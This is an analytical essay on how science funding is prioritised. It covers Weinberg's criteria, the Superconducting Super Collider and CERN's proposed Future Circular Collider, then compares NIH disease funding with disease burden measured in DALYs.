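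Weinberg counted scientific merit as external because, he argued, it depends on what a field gives to others, so people inside the field cannot judge it. Other things being equal, the field with the most merit is the one that "contributes most heavily to and illuminates most brightly its neighboring scientific disciplines". X-rays were important partly because they extended the known spectrum of radiation, but much more because they let other scientists see what they could not see before. By this test, a field deserves more support if ignorance in it is holding up other fields, and less if it is isolated, however deep its own questions are.

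He then graded five fields, mostly in words:

| Field | Ripeness | People | Technological merit | Scientific merit | Social merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Highest | Highest | Probably very high (medicine) | A+ | Very high |
| High-energy physics | High | "The best" | Essentially nil, apart from by-products | Poor, remote from other sciences | Essentially nil, higher if East and West build a machine together |
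| Nuclear energy | Very high | Good | Very high | Wide ramifications | Very high |
| Behavioural sciences | Low, no agreed starting points | High quality | Not graded | Closely related to each other | Relevant to all of human life |
| Manned space exploration | Unclear | Competent | Perhaps military rockets | Remote from other sciences | Remote from human affairs |

Alvin Weinberg gave no rule for combining the grades. High-energy physics did very well on the internal criteria and badly on the external ones, but he wrote that its low grades would not have bothered him if the field were cheap. He strongly favoured supporting small-scale science even when it scored zero on every external criterion. He objected to the money high-energy physics required and, even more, to its taking brilliant people from fields that could do more for science and humanity.

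He ran a nuclear laboratory and thought nuclear energy deserved strong support even if its people and its links to other sciences got very low marks. In the Physics Today version, he admits to "passion and aspiration" for the field and says this makes him biased. *Criteria for scientific choice I, II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the original wording at length, and it has no such admission. The bias is relevant to his forecast that, with a tenth of the effort that was going into manned space flight, engineers could within fifteen years develop reactors that give mankind energy for millions of years.

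Weinberg also saw that his test of scientific merit was hard to apply in practice. When physicists discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, nobody could have guessed that chemists would use it to work out molecular structures. He replied that choices are always hard, and that only expensive science really has to face them. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone estimate what a collider will contribute to neighbouring fields in forty years.

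John Adams, an accelerator builder who had led CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, thought one could avoid such judgments. In *Megaloscience*, an essay in the same anthology, he proposed counting the active university scientists in each field, multiplying each count by the cost of keeping one scientist in that field working efficiently, and adding up the results. A high-energy physicist cost about £30,000 a year. Adams liked the method because it "avoids subjective judgments about the relative merit of the various research fields". But if a botanist costs £5,000, a country that follows the method will pay six times as much for a physicist's year as for a botanist's. That is hard to justify unless the physicist's year is worth about six times as much, and people who use the method accept that judgment without having to defend it.

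### Weisskopf's reply

Victor Weisskopf, then director-general of CERN, answered in June 1964, and Physics Today printed his letter with a response as Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two Open Letters*. Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria, including the one that judges a field's scientific merit by what it contributes to neighbouring fields. He also agreed that high-energy physics had little technological merit, but he could not see how anyone would call it remote. Protons and neutrons are the basis of all matter "and therefore of all science", so questions about their structure and stability seemed to him central to science. He wrote that the theory of relativity is also irrelevant to most research outside high-energy physics, yet its insight into space and time would have justified more effort than the world was spending on his field. He added that astronomers had just found violent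 events in the centres of galaxies that subnuclear particles might help to explain.

Weinberg replied that he did not doubt that high-energy physics was intellectually exciting. The issue was how fast to push it relative to its competitors, and few sciences were "waiting breathlessly" for its results. Quantum mechanics had been urgent in 1926, he said, because the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science. He could not imagine high-energy physics having a comparable effect. Relativity had been cheap to discover, and he did not object to cheap discoveries.

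Weisskopf and Weinberg agree about the criteria and nearly all the facts, but they define relevance differently. For Weisskopf, a field is relevant to others if it explains what the things they study are made of, while for Weinberg it has to help them make progress. Weinberg's definition is more useful for setting a budget, because one can ask chemists and biologists which results they are waiting for. By Weisskopf's definition, the study of matter's smallest parts rates highly whatever the chemists say. Someone who cares most about understanding the universe may want exactly that, but it is a preference, and the shared vocabulary of "scientific merit" hid the two men's disagreement about it.

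*The CERN 300 GeV accelerator* (Gibbons, 1970) later applied the criteria to CERN's next big machine. In *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?* (2003), the physicist Allan Bromley, science adviser to the first President Bush, credited Weinberg with pioneering this kind of analysis. Bromley held the post from 1989 to 1993, while Americans were arguing over a much larger collider.

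### The Superconducting Super Collider

In July 1983 a panel that advised the US Department of Energy on high-energy physics gave highest priority to the Superconducting Super Collider, or SSC, according to Glashow and Lederman (1985). The SSC would make protons collide at an energy of 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV), more than 60 times the energy of CERN's collider at the time. Sheldon Glashow and Leon Lederman, two leading particle physicists, argued that the machine was necessary. Pell, in an essay on the debate, writes that they thought it worth $3 billion because of the challenge it presented, possible technological spin-offs, and national pride and duty. These are reasons for wanting a collider, and someone who cares little about national pride can reasonably give them less weight. Another advocate, writing in Physics Today (1987), described the thorough experimental look that physicists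 wanted at the TeV energy scale as something the scale itself "invites, indeed demands."

Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate in particle physics and no relation to Alvin, made a more careful case for the SSC. He testified to Congress in 1987 and described his reasoning later that year in *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*. By then the estimate was $4.4 billion, in 1986 dollars, for a ring about 53 miles round. He confessed to a nightmare in which a tribunal asked him why finding the Higgs boson was worth that much money. The simplest account of how two of nature's forces came to differ predicts this particle. Part of his answer was that the machine was certain to find something. It would discover the Higgs boson if the particle existed and had a mass below about 850 GeV. If not, other known particles would have to interact strongly with each other, and the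 SSC could discover that instead.

He conceded to his opponents that money for condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, was more likely to produce technology soon, and that the field was just as profound intellectually. He even thought that solid state physicists and biologists probably already knew all they needed to know about elementary particles. That last concession would have nearly defeated his case under Alvin Weinberg's test.

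Steven Weinberg relied on a different value, how fundamental a science is. When scientists ask why a law of nature is true, they usually find part of the answer in a more general law. Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and quantum mechanics explains chemistry, at least in principle. Anyone who keeps asking "why?" ends up at the level of the very small, where these explanations seem to converge. He did not mean that particle physics would replace the other sciences. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of data in which nobody could recognize turbulence or temperature. But he thought the convergence was a fact about the universe, and that it made particle physics in some sense more fundamental than other fields.

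Even if he was right about the convergence, spending $4.4 billion on the collider made sense only if following the arrows one step further was worth more than whatever else the money would buy. Some people do care that much about the ultimate laws of nature. Robert Wilson, the physicist who led the laboratory now called Fermilab, was frank about the value judgment in 1969, when he told Congress that an accelerator had nothing to do directly with defending the country "except to make it worth defending". A legislator could understand the physics and still disagree with him.

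Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in condensed matter physics, testified against the SSC. His 1972 article *More is Different* described how large collections of particles need new concepts of their own. On that view, discovering those concepts is as fundamental as discovering particles. In *The Case Against the SSC* he wrote that he opposed the project only insofar as it competed for resources that he thought other work needed more. This is the opportunity cost argument, and one can accept it along with everything Steven Weinberg said about the arrows. Lederman replied in *The SSC Deserves Better Criticism* that every major project has had critics, and that requiring unanimity would have prevented the pyramids and the Panama Canal. But Anderson was objecting that other research would lose resources, which has little to do with whether everyone agrees. The letter *What Cost the Supercollider*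 cited Alvin Weinberg's article and repeated his worry about people, warning that the SSC would divert scarce scientists from more promising work.

### How Congress cancelled it

The price kept rising. The Texas Observer (1993) put it at $8 billion in August, and *Professors Deplore Supercollider's Cancellation* (Park, 1993) put it at $11 billion in October. These figures overstate the real growth because they are in dollars of different years and may not cover the same items, but much of the growth was real. The argument from fundamentality does not depend on price, so it supports the machine equally well at $3 billion and at $11 billion. Christensen wrote in *SSC Shutdown*, a letter to *The Scientist*, that something can be worth doing but not at any cost.

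The House of Representatives rejected the SSC's budget in June 1992. Forty physicists, 21 of them Nobel laureates, wrote to President Bush and Congress that they were "shocked and dismayed", and another 2,032 scientists joined them within three weeks, according to Physics Today. The project survived that year. In 1993 the House voted against it again, the Senate tried to rescue it, and in October Congress cancelled it. The government couldn't recover the roughly $2 billion it had already spent, so the decision was whether a working collider was worth the remaining $9 billion or so, three times what Glashow and Lederman had requested for the whole machine.

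The Texas Observer described a debate full of slogans about the deficit, jobs for Texans and infant formula for poor mothers, so the cancellation should not be read as a victory for condensed matter physics. Steven Weinberg, in a passage that Jacobs (2012) reproduces, thought legislators mostly care about their constituents' economic interests. He also recalled a radio programme with a congressman who opposed the SSC and said the country had to set priorities. Weinberg asked whether learning the laws of nature didn't deserve a high priority, and the congressman said "No." Weinberg told this as a sad story, and perhaps it is, but he asked the right question and the congressman answered it honestly.

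### The Future Circular Collider

CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27 km ring that started up in 2008. Engineers are now upgrading it for its last period of operation, from 2030 to 2041. In 2024 the CERN Council, which represents the laboratory's member states, asked the field to recommend a successor. Particle physicists sent in more than 260 submissions, according to Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo*. They debated the proposals in Venice in June 2025, and a strategy group drafted its recommendations that December. In Budapest in May 2026, the Council unanimously adopted the updated European Strategy for Particle Physics, which names the electron-positron Future Circular Collider (FCC-ee) as the preferred next machine. Costas Fountas, the Council's president, describes the process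 in *Regrouping for success* (2026). The Council will decide around 2028 whether to build the FCC-ee.

The FCC-ee would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, in a 91 km tunnel. Its collisions would have much less energy than the LHC's but would be cleaner, so physicists could measure the Higgs boson and other known particles very precisely. The FCC-ee might run from about 2045 to 2070. CERN could then install a proton collider in the same tunnel with about seven times the energy of the LHC.

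According to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026), the first machine would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs, or about $19 billion. Swissinfo's *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* explains where the money might come from. Member states would pay half, the European Union would pay about 2.7 billion francs, and private donors have pledged €860 million, which leaves roughly 4 billion francs to find. But the EU's share is only in a draft budget, and Germany, CERN's largest contributor, objects to using that budget. Without the EU money, the gap would be nearly 7 billion francs.

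If the full machine is unaffordable, the physicists' second choice is a scaled-down version of it. This version would have two places where the beams collide instead of four, 40% less power for accelerating the particles, and no programme to study the top quark, the heaviest known particle. It would save about 15%, or 2.3 billion francs, which is less than the funding gap even if the EU pays its full contribution. It cannot save much more because digging the tunnel takes over a third of the budget. Karl Jakobs, who led the strategy process, says the community would consider linear colliders or a new machine in the existing LHC tunnel only if this version is also unaffordable.

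In October 2026 Mark Thomson, CERN's director-general, was touring European capitals to ask for funding. According to *CERN* (2026), in the Greek financial paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, he told the Financial Times that scaling the project down would send a very bad message to young people. He also said that he might be slightly biased as a particle physicist. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) notes that Germany had already doubted whether the project was affordable, and that European governments also face ageing populations and rising defence costs.

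### Is the scientific case settled?

Before the vote, Swissinfo reported that the science behind the collider "is settled" and that only the funding was not. Florencia Canelli, the Swiss scientific delegate to the CERN Council, argued for it in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (2026), which has a summary describing the scientific case as clear. Fountas writes that the strategic question "is now answered". Thomson is more exact, describing a consensus "within the particle physics community".

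That community compared colliders only with other colliders. Nobody asked it whether 15 billion francs would do more good in astronomy, materials science or vaccine research, and it would have been a poor judge of that. Alvin Weinberg had described this kind of panel, whose members can say how best to do particle physics but not why society should pay this much for it. The same had been true in the United States with the SSC. Steven Weinberg said in 1987 that the country's particle physicists agreed on which accelerator to build next, and that other physicists were strongly opposed. Both statements were true because the two groups were answering different questions.

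Even among colliders, the best machine may not be the best value for money. Jakobs calls the alternatives inferior because the FCC-ee could study more physics, is more advanced, and prepares the way for the later proton collider. An alternative that delivered 60% of the results for 40% of the price would be inferior in his sense, but a government might still prefer it and spend the savings on something else. Some member states have asked for a comparison of the options to take to their finance agencies. According to Fountas, CERN's management has promised one as an exercise on paper, but the Council did not support developing alternatives in parallel with the FCC.

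There are decent reasons for this, since design work is expensive and a laboratory that promotes two machines may get neither. Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who works with CERN, told Swissinfo that proposing another option just to save money risks shrinking the field. But by 2028 a government that doubts the FCC will have no fully developed alternative to choose. Supporters could then truthfully call the FCC the only option ready to build, partly because the Council had chosen not to prepare another.

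The FCC-ee would do well on Alvin Weinberg's internal criteria. About 1,500 experts contributed to a feasibility study, which found no technical barrier to building it, and the field has excellent people. The external criteria are harder:

- **Technological merit.** Thomson mentions high-temperature superconductors, which have uses in energy and medicine, and the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN in 1989. But a funder who wants better superconductors can pay for research on superconductors, and the Web says little about what the next 15 billion francs would produce.
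- **Scientific merit.** The measurements might help to explain dark matter, the invisible mass that astronomers detect through its gravity. Cosmologists would care about that very much. It is less clear who else is waiting for the results.
- **Social merit.** In 1963 Weinberg wrote that the expense of high-energy physics would become a virtue if East and West built an accelerator together. Chinese physicists now want to join the FCC, but CERN has expelled Russia since its invasion of Ukraine.

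The case for the FCC-ee also lacks the guarantee that Steven Weinberg could offer for the SSC. The collider would certainly measure known particles more precisely, but those measurements may not reveal anything new. Asked why CERN has found nothing comparable to the Higgs boson since 2012, Thomson said that such events happen once every 50 or perhaps 100 years. If such discoveries occur randomly at that rate, a machine running for 25 years has a 22% to 39% chance of making one. This estimate is crude, because discoveries depend on which machines exist and precise measurements are valuable even without a major discovery, but it gives a minister a better starting point than the word "settled".

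People who live above the proposed tunnel have objections that ranking colliders against each other can't address. Noé21, a Geneva association, leads a campaign against the project's electricity consumption, carbon emissions and 8 million cubic metres of excavated material. CERN replies that construction would emit about a third as much carbon as the 2024 Paris Olympics, and that electricity use would stay in line with the LHC's. Residents who accept these projections can still think the collider isn't worth the disruption.

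### The next step and the loss of expertise

Physicists often present the FCC as the natural successor to the LHC, and CERN has followed this path before. It dug the present tunnel for an electron-positron collider that ran until 2000, then reused it for the LHC. That made sense because the tunnel already existed, but the FCC needs a new one. The precedent is therefore a much better argument for putting a second machine in a new tunnel than for digging the tunnel in the first place. If anything, it favours the colliders that would use the existing one. Maurizio Pierini, a physicist at CERN, told Swissinfo that the FCC would put the laboratory on a path to secure its future for 100 years. That is a reason to hesitate for anyone who doubts that particle physics should have first claim on such sums until the 2120s.

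The schedule reflects the same wish for continuity. The LHC stops in 2041, and CERN wants a decision by 2028 to avoid a long gap in which physicists would have no data and students would go elsewhere. Canelli says it is important for students to see a thriving field with a clear vision. Fountas told Swissinfo that leadership in the field is at stake, and that the most talented 5% of researchers will move to wherever they can do the work that interests them.

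The end of the SSC is the obvious warning for the next collider. Glashow told Park that 50 years of triumphant American research had ended, and Lederman said in Physics Today that the government had decided the field had no future in the United States. Canelli began her doctorate at Fermilab a few years later and remembers a quiet sadness there. But Americans kept doing particle physics, and about 2,000 of them now work with CERN, more than from any other country. The United States lost its lead, though much of the expertise survived because CERN was building a machine where physicists could use it.

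If nobody builds the FCC, there may be no such refuge, so the argument is stronger today than it was in 1993. The world could lose skills that would take decades to rebuild. But Alvin Weinberg thought the main drawback of high-energy physics was that it occupied people who would be very good at something else, and these are the people CERN hopes to attract.

The loss is also less certain than it sounds. China had its own design for a similar collider but left it out of its plan for 2026 to 2030. Yifang Wang, who leads that project, told Physics Today that his community would rather join the FCC for now. If the FCC has not been approved by 2029, they will ask their own government again.

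## Disease research at the US National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, spends about two and a half times the price of CERN's proposed collider every year. The division of that money among diseases results from thousands of smaller decisions, not from a single vote like the one CERN's member states will take on the collider. Since the 1990s researchers have compared what NIH spends on each disease with the harm the disease does, and they have usually found a weak match. Whether a weak match is a fault depends on value judgments that most of the comparisons leave unstated.

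### How money reaches a disease

NIH had a budget of over $47 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institutes of Health (NIH)* (2025). It has 27 institutes and centers, most of which specialize in a disease, a body system, a stage of life or a field of science. The money passes through several hands:

1. The institutes discuss their priorities with the NIH director, who negotiates a budget with the health department and the White House budget office.
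2. Congress sets a separate budget for 24 of the 27 institutes and centers.
3. Researchers propose projects, often on topics of their own choice. Panels of other scientists score the proposals on their importance, their rigor and feasibility, and the team's expertise and resources.
4. An advisory council at each institute reviews the scored proposals, and the institute funds what it can afford. In 2023 NIH funded 21.4% of applications for research project grants.
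5. NIH sorts the funded projects into more than 280 overlapping categories and publishes what it spent on each.

Nobody in this process is required to consider how much harm a disease does. The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) found that neither Congress nor the institutes explicitly consider this harm, called disease burden, when they divide money. Reviewers can count it towards a project's importance, but the scoring criteria don't mention it.

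NIH sorts projects into disease categories after funding them, so most of the published figures are totals of past awards rather than budgets that anybody set. In 2019, NIH spent $112 million on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that makes breathing progressively harder. That figure is the total for projects that passed review and had something to do with COPD. The categories also overlap, so a study of how neurons work may count towards dementia, depression and brain injury at once.

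Congress occasionally decides how much the NIH must spend on a particular disease. For years its appropriations committees declined to, and in 2014 they warned that setting an amount for any one disease would create "a dangerous precedent" and could politicize peer review. Two years later they reserved $926 million for Alzheimer's research. The amount for Alzheimer's rose to $2.8 billion for 2020, and the appropriations documents for 2024 included set amounts for more than 40 research or program areas.

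Congress had always divided the money between institutes, although the committees' warning implied that the division had been apolitical until then. A 2003 review found that Congress had most often created institutes because health advocates persuaded it to. Typically, an advocacy group won an office for its disease, and the office later became a center and sometimes an institute. Donna Shalala, the health secretary in 1993, was more straightforward than the committees, telling a House hearing that this was government money and that elected politicians had a right to say what they thought was important, although NIH would prefer more flexibility.

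The amount of advocacy for a disease doesn't necessarily match the number of people it kills. The Congressional Research Service cites work by the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best, who found few organizations and little lobbying for lung cancer but a great deal of both for Alzheimer's disease. In 2022 lung cancer killed about 132,000 Americans and Alzheimer's about 120,000. Best also found less advocacy for mental illness and for preventable diseases. If people care less about diseases they associate with smoking, that preference can affect the budget without anyone having to defend it.

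### What a DALY counts

The usual measure of the harm a disease does is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which dates from 1993. It adds early death and illness together:

DALYs = (deaths × years of life each person would still have had) + (years lived with the disease × a weight for its severity)

The weight runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose the life table gives a person of 38 another 50 years and a person of 80 another 10. One death at 38 then counts as much as five deaths at 80. If the weight for back pain is 0.1, one death at 38 also counts as much as 500 people living with back pain for a year. If the weight is 0.2, the number falls to 250. Epidemiologists can count the deaths and the cases of back pain, but how to weigh them against each other is a value judgment.

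The National Academies describe several disputes about disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Health experts originally chose the severity weights, and critics objected that the experts had not lived with the disabilities. Since the 2010 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, the source of most DALY figures, the weights have come from surveys of the public, so they now reflect the values of a larger group, most of whom haven't lived with the disabilities either. Critics also object that DALYs count an old person's death for less than a young person's. A related measure, the quality-adjusted life year, is so controversial that Congress has banned its use in certain decisions about insurance coverage and drug prices.

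DALYs also don't reflect how the harm is distributed. A thousand people who each lose a year count the same as twenty people who each lose fifty, so a rare and devastating disease can rank below a common and mild one. Someone who thinks the worst-off patients should come first would want a different measure, as would someone who cares about the strain on families, which DALYs leave out. One alternative, the cost of an illness to the economy, gives more weight to diseases of people with high earnings. Researchers mostly use DALYs because no other measure covers so many diseases so regularly, which is a good practical reason but doesn't make the measure neutral.

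### NIH funding compared with burden

In a 1999 study that became the model for these comparisons, Cary Gross and colleagues compared NIH's 1996 spending on 29 diseases with six measures of harm, including deaths, hospital days and the number of people affected. Only disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) clearly correlated with funding. AIDS, diabetes, dementia and breast cancer got more money than their DALYs predicted, while COPD, peptic ulcers and conditions around birth got less. DALYs explained about 39% of the variation in funding. Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues (2022) reported in *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* that the figure had fallen to about 33% by 2006.

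Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, asked whether NIH responds when burdens change. They compared 46 diseases in 2008 and 2019. The table shows some of their figures, with funding per DALY calculated from them:

| Disease | Share of US DALYs, 2019 | NIH funding, 2019 | Funding per DALY | Change in funding since 2008, after inflation |
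|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 0.4% | $3,037 million | $7,312 | −19% |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 1.8% | $2,398 million | $1,183 | +352% |
| Breast cancer | 1.3% | $709 million | $505 | −24% |
| Drug use disorders | 5.5% | $1,621 million | $265 | +25% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 8.1% | $1,443 million | $161 | −8% |
| Lung cancer | 3.8% | $419 million | $100 | +93% |
| COPD | 4.5% | $112 million | $22 | +16% |

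Disease burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), explained 29% of the variation in funding in 2019, while funding in 2008 explained 88%. When Ballreich and colleagues included all the variables in one model, burden was no longer statistically significant. They got similar results for 29 diseases over 23 years. Changes in burden and changes in funding were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. Drug use disorders, for example, caused 86% more DALYs in 2019 than in 2008, but their funding rose by only 25%.

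This is strong evidence that past budgets predict present ones, but weaker evidence that NIH ignores burden. Most diseases had nearly the same burden in both years, so the combined model can hardly separate the effect of a change in burden from chance. Its best estimate is that a disease whose burden grows by 1% gets about 0.55% more money, but the margin of error runs from a small cut to a rise of about 1.5%. The model also treats 2008 funding as given, although burden may have influenced that funding.

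Carter and Gevorkian found a weaker link between funding and disease burden in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*. Across 27 conditions from 1994 to 2019, DALYs explained on average only 13% of the variation in funding, even with HIV/AIDS removed as an outlier. With HIV/AIDS included, the figure for 2019 was below 2%, compared with 29% in the study by Ballreich and colleagues.

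Both teams took their 2019 figures from the same two databases. Their lists of diseases differ, but much of the gap between their results probably comes from the scale. Ballreich and colleagues used logarithms, which measure differences in percentages and reduce the influence of extreme values. Carter and Gevorkian used each disease's untransformed share of the money and the burden, so a single disease with $3 billion can dominate the result. Logarithms suit the question of whether diseases with more burden tend to get more money, while untransformed shares suit the question of where most of the dollars go. Quoting only one of the results can make NIH look either moderately responsive to disease burden or entirely unresponsive.

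The National Academies committee compared research funding with disease burden for 59 disease areas in 2021. Funding was low for the burden of ischemic heart disease, COPD, headaches, low back and neck pain, gallbladder disease and psoriasis. It was high for that of dementia, HIV/AIDS, birth defects, blindness and digestive diseases. The committee warned that such lists vary with the data, methods and values behind them. *Congress and Federal Health Agencies Should Take Steps* recommends that research funders, including Congress, consider both disease burden and unmet need. The committee counts a disease as underfunded only if its burden is high, existing treatments do too little about it, and current investment is too small to change that. This is a better test than a ratio of dollars to DALYs, though people still have to judge what counts as high, too little and too small.

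*Chronic conditions in women*, an article about an NIH framework for research on these conditions, summarizes work which found that diseases of women get less than their share of funding. The gap between funding and burden was nearly twice as large for diseases more common in women as for those more common in men. There are exceptions, such as breast cancer, which got $505 per DALY in the figures from Ballreich and colleagues, compared with $284 for prostate cancer and $144 for uterine cancer. The result also depends on the severity weights, because many conditions more common in women, such as migraine, cause pain for decades but few deaths. If the public thinks migraine is less bad than the people who have it do, DALYs understate how underfunded it is.

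Autoimmune diseases, which also affect more women than men, received about $1.08 billion from NIH in 2022, according to *Autoimmune Health Crisis*. That year Congress told NIH to set up an office for these diseases. Several of today's institutes began the same way.

### Research and disease worldwide

The burden of disease in the United States differs from the burden worldwide. According to *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, rich countries bear about 10% of the global burden of disease and publish close to 80% of the research. In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) examined how the match between research and disease burden has changed over time. They used a language model to help link 8.6 million articles from 1999 to 2021 to 16 groups of diseases, and compared each group's share of the articles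 with its share of the world's DALYs. Their main measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more.

The divergence fell by about half between 1999 and 2019 because infectious diseases became less of a burden, which brought the global burden of disease closer to what scientists were already studying. Changes in research priorities contributed almost nothing. Schmallenbach and colleagues recalculated the divergence with research shares frozen at their 1999 values and got almost exactly the same decline, which disappeared when they froze the burdens instead. They also checked whether research follows burden with a delay of up to ten years, and found no sign that it does.

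Covid-19 was the exception. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis accounted for 3% of disease research in 2019 and for 12% to 14% in the next two years. Scientists can evidently change topics quickly when the threat is obvious and funding is immediate.

### When proportional funding would be right

Most of these comparisons assume that research on a disease should be proportional to its burden. Schmallenbach and colleagues call this a "normative principle", and Kitcher's fair-share principle is the same idea. The editors of *PLoS Medicine* applied it to their own journal in *Are We Publishing “The Right Stuff”?* (2006), writing that each disease's share of the research they published should ideally be roughly equal to its share of the global burden. Carter and Gevorkian go further and treat weak correlations as evidence of inefficiency, which follows only if proportional funding would be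 efficient.

Suppose that spending x on a disease with burden D removes a share f(x) of that burden, and that f is the same for every disease. If a funder cares only about DALYs, the burdens are the weights in the earlier allocation formula, so the best split makes Dᵢf′(xᵢ) the same for every disease. Spending in proportion to burden, xᵢ = kDᵢ, is the best split for any set of burdens only if f′(x) is a constant divided by x. That would make f logarithmic, so each doubling of spending would remove the same additional share of a disease's burden.

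With other returns the answer changes a lot. Take two diseases, one with three times the burden of the other:

- If returns are logarithmic, the larger disease should get 75% of the money.
- If they diminish more slowly, like the square root of x, it should get 90%.
- If they diminish faster, like −1/x, it should get 63%.

In 2019, a disease with twice the burden of another got on average about 46% more money from NIH, close to the 41% more it would get in the last case. NIH's general tilt towards diseases with smaller burdens could therefore be right even judged by DALYs alone, if returns diminish quickly, but nobody knows whether they do. And f is surely not the same for every disease, since some are much easier to make progress on than others.

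Proportional spending makes more sense for treatment than for research. Treating a million patients costs far more than treating a thousand, but discovering a drug costs about the same however many people need it.

The benchmark also counts only DALYs, usually American ones. Dividing the money for the 46 diseases in proportion to their burden in 2019 would have given COPD about $1.6 billion instead of $112 million, and HIV/AIDS about $130 million instead of $3 billion. Someone who counts only Americans might accept the cut to HIV/AIDS, but not someone who counts everyone, because most people with HIV live outside the United States. The National Academies therefore note that HIV/AIDS may not be overfunded by global standards.

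Current burden also reflects earlier research. American deaths from HIV/AIDS fell from 45,000 in 1995 to 7,000 in 2013, and Nimgaonkar and colleagues credit much of the improvement to drugs that came out of a large research effort. Each success lowered the burden, which made the funding look more excessive. It can be right to move money away from a disease once good treatments exist, but the reason should be that further research would achieve less, which a low DALY count can't show by itself. Current burden can also understate the case for research, as with Alzheimer's, because its burden will probably grow as the population ages, and research takes years to produce results.

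### Opportunity, companies and basic research

NIH's leaders have long argued that scientific opportunity should guide funding as well as need. This is reasonable, because money spent on a terrible disease is wasted if nobody has a promising idea. Ballreich and colleagues reply that opportunities should shift between diseases over time. If NIH were following them, the same diseases would have to have offered the best prospects in 1996, 2008 and 2019, which would be odd. Opportunity also depends partly on past funding, which pays for the people and tools that make a field's next proposals look promising.

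There is very little direct evidence on returns. Nimgaonkar and colleagues compared total NIH funding for 38 disease categories from 2006 to 2017 with the change in each disease's burden and found no significant link, though they concede that this period may be too short for research to have an effect. They also found that diseases with more funding in 2007 had a higher burden in 2017. They interpret this as a sign that research helps, but it isn't, because more funding went with more disease. The likelier explanation is that common diseases stay common and well funded.

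Private spending is another reason for NIH not to fund diseases in proportion to their burden, since a public dollar may add more where companies spend little. The National Academies compared the drugs in development at 6,576 companies with the disease burden projected for the United States in 2030. Relative to burden, companies had many cancer drugs in development and few for mental disorders, a shortage NIH seems to partly make up for. Both companies and NIH seemed to neglect cardiovascular disease. That may not call for more research, though, because cheap and effective heart drugs already exist and many patients who need them don't take them. The comparisons are also rough, since they measure company research by the number of drugs and NIH research by dollars.

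The most common defence is that much of the research NIH funds isn't tied to a specific disease. Harold Varmus, who ran NIH in the 1990s, told a Senate committee in 1997 that much of its research would be hard or impossible to explain as part of a plan against a specific disease. Research on how microbes protect themselves, for example, led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The 46 diseases that Ballreich and colleagues examined account for only 60% of NIH's budget. Research on one disease can also help with others, as HIV drugs helped guide the development of treatments for hepatitis C.

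All this makes the published figure for a disease a poor guide to the amount of research that will eventually help its patients, which is a good reason not to take small gaps seriously. But it can explain a gap as large as the one between HIV/AIDS and COPD only if COPD patients benefit far more from basic research than HIV patients do, and there is no obvious reason why they would. Varmus's argument also concerns how much to spend on research without a target, and NIH still has to divide the rest among diseases.

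Each of the three defences could justify some departures from funding in proportion to disease burden, and each rests on facts that NIH could at least estimate. For the diseases with the largest gaps, NIH could publish a short explanation, for instance that it expects little from more COPD research or that it values HIV research for the sake of patients abroad. Without such explanations, outsiders can't tell whether NIH chose these funding levels deliberately or kept them out of habit.

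### What peer review adds

Peer reviewers compare proposals on different topics, so they may end up choosing between topics, even though peer review looks like the part of the system that is only about quality.

In *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards to African-American/black scientists* (2019), Travis Hoppe and colleagues examined why Black applicants were less likely than white applicants to win NIH's standard research grant. They followed applications from 2011 to 2015 through six stages and found that the gap grew at three of them: the choice of topic, the panel's decision whether to discuss the proposal, and the score. Black applicants more often proposed research on communities and populations, and such proposals had lower success rates than those on basic mechanisms. Topic choice accounted for more than a fifth of the funding gap after the researchers controlled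 for other factors, including the applicants' earlier achievements.

Michael Lauer and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the data and found that a tenth of the 148 topics accounted for half of the applications from Black scientists. Proposals on these topics did about as well in peer review as others, but NIH assigned them to institutes that funded a smaller share of the applications they received. This conclusion differed from a natural reading of the earlier results, which was that reviewers look down on community research.

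If two institutes each receive 100 equally good proposals, and one can fund 25 of them and the other 10, a proposal that reviewers rank 15th gets funded only at the first. Even if the reviewers are perfectly fair, the outcome depends on how Congress divided the money and how many people applied. Lauer and colleagues' result doesn't explain the whole racial gap, since Hoppe and colleagues also found differences in discussion and scoring. But it points to budgets rather than reviewers as the reason some topics are funded less often, and nobody had explicitly decided that community research should be harder to fund.

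Peer reviewers favor work that seems likely to succeed. According to the National Academies, proposals with plenty of preliminary data, from scientists with a long record of NIH funding, do better than new ideas from new researchers. The Academies also mention the complaint that NIH concentrated on one theory of Alzheimer's disease, which blames deposits of the protein amyloid, at the expense of other approaches. Preliminary data are good evidence that a project will work, but they are easiest to get in a field that already has funding.

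### The cost of changing topic

NIH has usually already committed most of a year's budget to projects that run for several years, so it can't redirect much at once. This explains why budgets change little from one year to the next, but not why they changed so little in eleven years. If every grant lasted five years, an institute could replace its entire portfolio twice in that time.

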